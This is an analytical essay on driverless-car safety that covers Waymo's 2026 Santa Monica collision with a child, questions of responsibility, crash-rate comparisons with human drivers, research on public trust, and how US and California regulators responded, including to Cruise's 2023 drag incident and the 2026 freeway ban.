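Waymo itself invited the comparison with a human driver after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign beside an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called 911.

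Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said the child had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her. By Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and with more than five times the energy, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed.

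The comparison is fair within its limits, and in one way it favors people, since no real driver is fully attentive all the time. But Waymo's published method for such comparisons puts an imagined human in the Waymo's position and at its speed, and tests only how well that person would have reacted. It assumes that 17 mph was a sensible speed. Many parents driving past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time would have gone more slowly.

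A rough calculation from Waymo's figures shows how much this matters. Over a given distance, a given rate of braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car that started braking at the same place and just as hard, but from 15 mph, would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not published the Waymo's speed inside that slower zone.

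Other comparisons make the car look better. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit near schools and many human drivers don't. A typical driver might have hit the girl much harder, but a very careful one might not have hit her at all, so whether the Waymo did well depends on which driver it should match.

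NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo's model cannot show whether it did. In June the company announced a more realistic model, built with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands, but Waymo (2026) describes this one too as a benchmark for avoiding collisions, so it may have the same limit. The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

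### Is there a responsibility gap?

Ordinary blame requires some control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people who build and run machines that learn can lack both, because the machines' behaviour comes partly from training and experience and cannot be fully predicted. On his view, it would be unfair to hold those people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, and the machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is responsible.

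Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, or the commander, who could not control which target it chose. He also argued that the weapon itself cannot be held responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and nobody can make a machine suffer. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because war is permissible only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

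Tempe is a poor example of such a gap. The NTSB identified the decisions behind the crash, and most of them had nothing to do with machine learning. People at Uber chose to discard an object's tracking history, to suppress braking for a second and to put only one person in the car. They had reversed all three decisions by the time testing resumed in December 2018. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September of that year, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her and stopped in time. Since Uber could prevent such a failure within months by changing its own decisions, it had control over the crash in the relevant sense.

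The argument is stronger for Waymo's school bus failures, since probably nobody at the company foresaw that its cars would misclassify a stopped bus as waiting for them. But people are often responsible for harm when they could foresee the kind of harm and not the particular case. A dog's owner is responsible for keeping it on a lead, even without knowing whom it would bite. A company that sends new software to thousands of cars can be sure that some release will contain a dangerous mistake, even if it doesn't know which. It also learns from each incident, and Waymo knew much more when it turned down the Austin district's request to keep its cars off the roads at school times than when the first school bus case came up.

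The philosopher Sven Nyholm assigns responsibility to the people who can monitor, stop and update self-driving cars. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that users share responsibility collectively, because they all take part in a practice that puts others at risk. They suggested a tax or compulsory insurance to pay for the harm. Participants in experiments by Awad and colleagues seem to have had a weaker form of this intuition, since they gave some blame even to people riding in fully automated cars. Collective responsibility is hard to apply to a taxi passenger like Joel Johnson, who owned no part of the car and could not steer it.

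The remaining gap in responsibility is mostly due to the number of people involved. Uber's engineers, managers and executives each contributed to the failure, and it would be hard to prove that any one of them had been criminally careless. A company can pay compensation for what its staff did together, but prosecutors need to identify a person who did something specific. In Tempe, that person was the safety driver, who had been watching or listening to television.

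Danger can also remain when everyone has done their job well. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compared autonomous weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand most floods but not every one, and if they met a reasonable standard, nobody is to blame when an extraordinary flood destroys it. People are responsible for setting the standard and meeting it. If NHTSA decides that 17 mph was a reasonable speed past that queue of cars in Santa Monica, the girl's injury may have been an accident for which nobody is to blame.

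### Blaming the car

Saying that a car went rogue attributes the failure to the car, which cannot be held responsible for it. A car cannot pay compensation, explain itself to an inquiry or decide to be more careful near schools, and police have had trouble even ticketing one. Engineers can modify it or take it off the road, but a person has to make that decision.

Saying that a car went rogue can work like Elish's crumple zone, except that the vehicle absorbs the blame instead of a human. At Three Mile Island, people blamed the operators and paid less attention to the design of the control room. With a driverless car, people can blame the vehicle and pay less attention to the decisions about speed, braking and staffing. But the company may not get less blame. In Dawtry and Callan's experiments, calling a machine an "autonomous robot" added to its blame without taking any from its human manager,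 and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI that chose its own goal no more than one that chose only the means. People who hear that a car went rogue may well be just as angry with the company, but they will have less idea what to ask it to change.

Saying loosely that a car "went rogue" gives its maker a defence that the facts seldom support. If a car really had acted on a purpose that nobody gave it and nobody could have detected, its makers would have a much better excuse than Uber had, and something like Matthias's responsibility gap would open. Waymo has not tried to use this defence for Santa Monica. Axios reported Waymo's position that the car had performed exactly as planned. If so, the speed at which it passed the school was part of the plan, and the people who made the plan can answer for it.

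## Do these accounts change how far people trust driverless cars?

People can trust driverless cars too much or too little. Whether a story about a rogue car misleads readers depends partly on how dangerous the cars are. The best available measure of that danger is their crash rate compared with that of human drivers on similar streets.

### Waymo's crashes and everyone else's

The largest comparison of driverless and human crashes comes from Waymo itself, and covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the crashes in its mandatory reports to NHTSA with the crashes police recorded for human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report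 about a third of them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently checked incidents from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact during those years, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars. They excluded about a quarter, including incidents on private property and events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles.

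| Who counted | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to tell the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

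The near-match on injuries is partly luck, because the two teams used very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use, while the IIHS team used police records for a whole urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars come out 90 per cent below the first benchmark and 76 per cent below the second. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one only in Austin, by 3 per cent, and that figure rests on two crashes.

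Nearly half of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from intersections. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while its cars had 15. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected for human drivers and 88 for Waymo, and the driverless car is usually the one in front. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at every American operator and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

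### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, by the transport writer David Zipper (January 2026), collects the main objections to the claim that robotaxis are safer, and quotes Philip Koopman on empty cars. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, and an empty car has no passengers to injure in a crash. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised the first figure to 44 per cent, which closes about 42 per cent of the gap.

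Claims about how bad the crashes are need a serious correction for empty seats, but empty seats don't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo's airbags open whether or not anybody is on board, and the fall in airbag crashes is as large as the fall in injuries. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate for crashes in which nobody was hurt was also 63 per cent lower than the human rate, which empty seats can't account for.

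Henry Liu, who runs a vehicle testing centre at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which only partly answers his objection. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities, so the researchers could not adjust for speed limits.

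The argument over deaths is more technical. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for every death. That makes Waymo look worse than average. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author discloses being married to a Google employee, identified the flaw in this comparison. A two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements, so dividing Waymo's miles by involvements and everyone else's by deaths counts Waymo's crashes more heavily. Human drivers cover about 56 million miles per involvement in a fatal crash, and Waymo had covered about 64 million. In one of Waymo's two crashes, a speeding driver hit a queue of stopped cars. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of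 a Waymo and another car then killed him.

Neither figure proves much. At one death per 80 million miles, Waymo's whole history would include only three or four deaths, so a single crash can reverse the comparison. Koopman estimates that Waymo would have to drive about 2 billion miles before anyone could draw clear conclusions, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to judge fatal crashes separately. For crashes in general, The Argument's reply to Zipper is still stronger, because the numbers are large and the gap is wide.

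Small numbers have already misled people in the other direction, by making driverless cars look more dangerous. In July 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported a finding that Waymo's cars had 1.5 times as many crashes with death or serious injury per mile as New York's for-hire vehicles. The calculation compared three Waymo crashes nationwide with 16 for-hire crashes in the city. The researchers later retracted the finding, citing discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans, one of the groups behind it, now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* and still recommends that companies compare their cars with professional drivers. That is a fair request, because robotaxis replace taxis more often than they replace drunk drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for this comparison.

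### What a good average hides

These totals leave out incidents such as a Waymo passing a school bus without hitting a child. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point about the IIHS study, which it says also omits cars that stop in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. The 2026 incidents involving closed freeway lanes are missing too, because both comparisons cover only surface streets. The figures and the "rogue" stories are therefore largely about different events, and someone could accept every figure in the table and still be right to worry about how the cars will handle the next flood.

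A new fault can also go unnoticed in a large average. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one in 90 million. Waymo had counted 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so its cars drove roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If a bad release tripled the risk of a serious crash, there would be one every 30 million miles, or about every eight weeks. The school bus fault of 2025 was on the road for about that long before Waymo finished replacing the faulty software.

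A passenger therefore has good reason to trust a Waymo on an ordinary city street, but less reason to trust it with a closed freeway lane. There is even less reason to trust other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that these companies do not have to publish their mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the lack of a common yardstick adds to public distrust. That is plausible, but it is Axios' judgment rather than a measurement.

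### A car called Iris

The clearest experiment on trust comes from *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. After driving for about six minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the car and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid.

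People rated a self-driving car named Iris as more capable of thought than an unnamed one, and they trusted it more on a measure combining all the evidence. The difference in trust was about half the typical spread in people's scores. Most of it came from physical reactions to the crash. Participants with Iris had smaller rises in heart rate, and observers who watched the videos thought they looked less startled. The gap in how much participants said they trusted the car was too small to distinguish from chance.

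A calm reaction isn't quite the same as trust. An experimenter in the room explained the unnamed car's features and what was about to happen, while Iris gave much the same script itself. A friendly voice in the car might calm people without changing their opinion of its driving.

Participants blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, although the other driver had plainly caused the crash. But they blamed Iris less than the unnamed car. The score covered the engineers and the company as well as the car, so Iris's personality may have reduced blame for the maker too. Waytz and colleagues expected people to blame Iris less, reasoning that people tend to excuse a competent driver when somebody else hits them. They cautioned that their design could not show how people assign blame when the self-driving car is at fault. In that case, a name and a voice might increase blame, because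 a car that seems able to think also seems to have had a choice.

This is relevant to Waymo's calling its system a "Driver", though a product name in a press release is a much weaker cue than a voice talking to you for twelve minutes.

### After a crash

*Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) compared public sentiment before and after two crashes in March 2018, Uber's in Tempe and one involving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. This design can detect a sudden change in sentiment, but it cannot separate the effect of a death from the effect of the coverage, since almost everyone who learned of the crashes did so from the news.

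Surveys do not show a consistent link between crashes and fear of driverless cars. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that 63 per cent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car in late 2017 and 73 per cent in April 2018, which looks like an effect of the crashes. The figure also rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in early 2023, without a crash as notorious as Tempe. In early 2024, a few months after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a road in San Francisco, it was 66 per cent. By early 2025 it was about 61 per cent, and 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust such a car, up from 9 per cent a year before. Most respondents had never been near a robotaxi, and the question about fear did not concern any particular company.

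The most detailed study of a company's messages, *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* by Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, also concerns the Cruise crash. It covers the 29 posts that Cruise published on X between October 2023 and June 2024 and 433 public replies. At first Cruise mostly stressed that a human hit-and-run driver had struck the woman and knocked her into its car's path. Later in October it made the full video available, then posted nothing for about five months. When it returned in March 2024, it wrote about new technology and improvements.

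A program that matches words against a list of positive and negative terms rated 59 per cent of the replies positive and 21 per cent negative. Sentiment turned negative in April 2024, after the long silence, and recovered from mid-May. Testa and colleagues suggest that Cruise's defensive early messages may have limited the damage, though they describe the link as an association, not a cause.

Even that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. People who reply to a robotaxi company's posts are not typical of the public, and many of these were enthusiasts who wanted testing to continue. The word list can't detect irony, as Testa and colleagues acknowledge, and it may well count a reply as trusting because it mentions trust, even if only to deny it. Nearly two-thirds of the replies arrived on two days, 24 and 27 October, around California's suspension of Cruise's permits, so the later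 swings in mood reflect only a small number of people. The study also has no comparison case in which Cruise apologised at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the company's defensiveness.

### What riders do

Waymo's ridership kept growing through the Cruise crash, the school bus recall and the San Francisco power cut. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports 10,000 Waymo rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. The company passed 400,000 in February 2026 and reached roughly 500,000 by May.

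The growth in Waymo's rides is decent evidence that many people trust Waymo enough to get in, but it is little evidence about everyone else. Waymo added cars and cities throughout, so rides could multiply while the share of residents willing to take one stayed the same or fell. The growth also can't show how the Cruise crash affected trust in Cruise, which stopped carrying passengers.

Comparing riders with people who have never ridden has a similar problem. Riders will nearly always report more trust, partly because an uneventful trip is reassuring and partly because frightened people don't book one. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to offer free rides to a random half of a group of willing volunteers and question everyone before and afterwards. Joel Johnson planned to keep riding after his bad trip in Chandler, which shows that experience can outweigh one failure. People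 who knew Waymo only from his video had no experience of their own to weigh against it.

### Failures, vivid stories and talk of intent

Serious failures probably lower trust, at least for a while. The evidence is the timing of changes in opinion around 2018, but later surveys show that fear can also rise without an obvious trigger and fall slightly after a notorious crash. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. Regulators and executives did shut down both programmes, but they may have done so without any change in public opinion.

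It is much harder to establish whether vivid coverage lowers trust further, because the worst failures attract the most vivid stories. Researchers could test this well by showing one group Mike Johns's video of his eight laps of a car park and giving another group a two-sentence description of the same routing fault, then asking both whether they would take a Waymo to the airport. The experiments on crash headlines used a similar design, but they measured blame and support for penalties. People can blame a company for one crash without expecting the next ride to be dangerous, so we can't infer trust from those results.

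The only related randomised experiment concerns talk of intent, and its result was the opposite of what one might expect, since people trusted Iris more when it seemed to have a mind. This is most likely because trust has several parts. Waytz and colleagues distinguish belief in another's competence from belief in its goodwill, honesty and predictability, and they were mainly interested in competence. They predicted that a military robot would seem both more lethal and more sinister if it appeared able to plan. Similarly, a robotaxi that "evades capture" would presumably seem cleverer than a van stuck behind some cones, but people would be much less willing to put their children in it.

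If the word "rogue" makes a car seem more competent but less well-meaning, a survey that asks only "Do you trust driverless cars?" could miss the word's effect, because the two changes would partly offset each other. A better survey would ask separately whether the car can drive well, whether it would stop if told to, and whether the company would tell the truth about a crash. Calling the Chandler van "rogue" would push readers towards the wrong answer to the second question, since the van did stop once it received the right signal.

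## How have regulators responded, and do public accounts influence them?

People who distrust driverless cars can refuse to ride in them but still have to share the road with them. Regulators decide whether the cars are allowed on public roads. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states license drivers and make traffic law, so a car driven by software falls under both.

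### What the federal government can do

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report the most serious crashes within days. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, counts 927 reports in the previous twelve months. Since 2021, companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious.

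If crash reports or other evidence point to a defect, NHTSA can open an investigation, demand records and eventually order a recall. It rarely has to order one, because most companies file a recall before the agency forces them to. People often call these recalls voluntary, but a manufacturer that concludes its cars have a safety defect must by law tell NHTSA within five working days.

The reporting order covers only crashes, but many of the failures that alarm people aren't crashes. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane entries behind its November 2026 recall, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a crash report either. For these events, NHTSA depends on companies' own disclosures, complaints and the news.

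### California's permits and its new rules

California requires a company to have a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars. To charge passengers, the company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, under rules set out in CPUC (2026), which approved a Waymo filing in August.

Until 2026, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, froze at junctions, got in the way of emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

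New rules adopted on 28 April 2026 filled that gap. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can limit how many cars a company runs and where, when and on which types of road they drive. It can also require a person to be in the car. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once instead of giving 30 days' notice. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

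The rules also let police cite a car that has nobody in it. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no set fine. According to the Assembly briefing, it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do with a notice, whereas a human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety specialist Koopman said that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping score might be enough to motivate it.

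Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, for instance around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, though the cars may take longer to get out, according to the DMV announcement reprinted in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the Assembly briefing. The legislature had already required a dedicated phone line in a 2024 law.

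California's reporting rules would not help much with a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting its mistake. Companies must now send the DMV quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures, and cars that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines a reportable system failure as a "malfunction or degradation" that keeps the software from driving reliably, and counts it only if a human takes over. A Waymo that drives between the cones hasn't crashed or got stuck, and nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. The DMV would learn of the failure only if a police officer, a member of the public or the company reported it.

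California's rules let the DMV demand information about any incident after a credible report from the public or on "publicly accessible platforms", which presumably covers videos on social media.

### Who counts as the driver

In 2016, NHTSA told Google, whose car project became Waymo, that it would treat the software as the "driver" when interpreting certain federal vehicle standards, because those standards assume that every car has a driver. This did not make the software responsible for anything, and a company can still be held liable.

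| Rule | Who answers when the automated system is driving |
|---|---|
| Federal crash reports and recalls | The companies that make or operate the system |
| California's notices of noncompliance | The manufacturer, which includes a company such as Waymo that fits its system to other firms' cars |
| Texas traffic law | The owner of the automated driving system, treated as the operator |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with a person able to take over | The company that obtained authorisation for the car |
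| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with nobody able to take over | The authorised company, and a licensed operator that oversees the trip |

Driver assistance is different everywhere in the table. The person at the wheel is still the driver.

The British Act goes further than the American rules in settling in advance who is responsible. A car counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for most driving offences committed while the system is driving. They must still take over when the system prompts them to, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human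 drivers", a higher standard than the average driver.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. In 2025, the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the whole Act into force, so there is little experience of how it will work. When a company withheld safety information from American regulators in 2023, the authorities relied on more general laws.

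### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car, and its designers had programmed it to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision. The car then drove towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

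The software had misread the collision and failed to detect that someone was under the car, so it pulled over, which would be a reasonable response to a scraped door. To a bystander, this could easily have looked like a second hit-and-run. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a collision like this one.

Cruise's staff knew about the drag by the day after the crash, when they briefed city, state and federal officials. They played a recording of the crash but did not mention the drag. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant for officials to see the drag in the video without being told about it, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the drag out of its first written report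 to NHTSA and showed journalists a recording that ended before it.

The DMV learned of the drag from another government agency and obtained the full video. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

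The penalties came slowly. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors had stopped funding its robotaxis by the end of 2024.

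Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, a milder account than the one Cruise accepted in its agreement with prosecutors. On either account, people were responsible for the deception. The car had no way to hide anything, and its recording exposed them.

The case is also a good test of whether publicity drives regulators, because for three weeks there was very little publicity about the robotaxi dragging the woman. Public accounts said that a human driver had hit her and fled, and that the robotaxi happened to be in the next lane. Most people learned about the dragging when the DMV suspended the permits. The strongest action any American regulator had taken against a robotaxi company therefore began with information known to officials but not to the public.

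### California's freeway order

In November 2026, the DMV used its new powers to bar Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. It does not affect Waymo's service on other streets. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway trips "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working.

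Two recent events prompted the grounding, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In one, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV stressed that similar entries on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but that these had not worked.

The other event was the traffic break, in which a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while crews cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the Waymo edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating, until an officer swerved into the gap. The Waymo then returned to the line of traffic. A passenger in another car filmed it, and the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.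 One person posted it with the caption "California Highway Patrol Blockade 1, Waymo 0."

The patrol told reporters it had not been in touch with Waymo before or after the incident, and Potter found no report of a citation. The power to order cars out of an area would have helped little here, because the officers were improvising and the area they were closing moved along the freeway with them.

Sources give different dates for these events. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the Burlingame entries on 5 November and the traffic break on the 6th. Waymo's recall notice lists three entries on 9 November. These are probably the Burlingame entries, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on the 17th, places both the entries and the traffic break in the previous week. If the notice is right, the DMV acted within two days of the entries.

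Waymo responded by also stopping freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. Those cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles were the only ones of its 13 operating areas where it had been using freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with the 11 closed-lane entries it reported to NHTSA, covering less than six weeks. It still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

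Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in the conditions they are designed for before they can return to California's freeways. Nobody has announced a date for their return. The two federal recalls over closed lanes and manual traffic control followed later in November.

### Did the clip cause the order?

Some coverage suggested that the viral I-280 incident led to Waymo's removal from California freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, opened by blaming "a misbehaving Waymo" but later mentioned the construction zone. The summary line of Campbell (2026), *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, mentions only the traffic break. The CBS News headline, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*,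 instead links the block to construction zones. Woodard's (2026) headline, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, is the least accurate of these, since the car never got past the police.

The DMV said it found a hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, after an earlier attempt to fix the problem had failed. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the traffic break "also contributed", but the construction zone entries would probably have been enough on their own.

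The traffic break may well explain why the DMV wants proof that the cars respond properly to emergency vehicles, but this doesn't show that the video of it, which has 3.3 million views, influenced the agency. Highway patrol officers were there, and the patrol is a state agency, so the DMV could have learned what happened from them.

*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported on the clip on 11 November, the day the order took effect. Officials may have seen the clip while they were deciding, and it may have led them to act sooner, but only the department's internal messages could show whether it did.

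### Loud failures and quiet ones

If publicity were what moved regulators, the most famous failures should have led to the most action. The record is much more mixed.

| Incident | Publicity | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo van blocks a road in Chandler, May 2021 | Passenger's video, international coverage | No recall |
| Pony.ai test car hits a road divider and a sign, October 2021 | No widely shared video | California halted its driverless testing; recall of three cars |
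| Two Waymos hit a towed pickup, December 2023 | Little until the recall | Recall of 444 cars |
| Waymo drives Mike Johns round a car park, December 2024 | Passenger's video, widely shared | No recall |
| Waymo drives round a school bus in Atlanta, September 2025 | Video on television news | Federal investigation, then a recall |
| Waymo drives on the wrong side of a road in Inglewood, June 2026 | Local television | None known |

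In the least known case, Pony.ai lost its driverless permit in California after a single crash. The company was testing a car without a driver when a tiny rounding discrepancy led a diagnostic program to conclude that the car was in the wrong place. The driving software shut itself down, and the car hit a sign less than 2.5 seconds later. This was an ordinary malfunction caused by an error in the code. No story about a rebellious car followed, because hitting a sign doesn't look deliberate.

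In Inglewood, by contrast, a driver filmed a Waymo stopped to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic, before it cut back in. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) mentions no official response. There may have been an unannounced one, since the DMV can request information from a company without telling the public.

Regulators seem to respond mostly to how dangerous a failure is and how likely it is to happen again. A car circling a car park is memorable, but it isn't very dangerous. These few cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't establish a general rule. A proper study would take several hundred incidents, rate how dangerous each one was, and check whether widely covered incidents led to more investigations than equally dangerous but little-known ones. Nobody appears to have done this for driverless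 cars.

The school bus case is the strongest evidence that public accounts do influence regulators, because NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of the Atlanta manoeuvre. Waymo's own monitoring had already caught one such case, so a recall might have followed even without the report.

Public accounts had also shaped the rules. According to the Assembly briefing, the DMV knew about cars getting stuck in traffic only through social media and news reports. San Francisco officials collected 911 calls about stopped cars and, in January 2023, used them to argue against letting Waymo expand its commercial service across the city. They suspected the calls reflected a small fraction of the stops, because most calls came late at night, when few people were around to notice. Complaints from the city's emergency services later led to the 2024 law behind the new citations and exclusion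 zones. Companies must now report stuck cars themselves.

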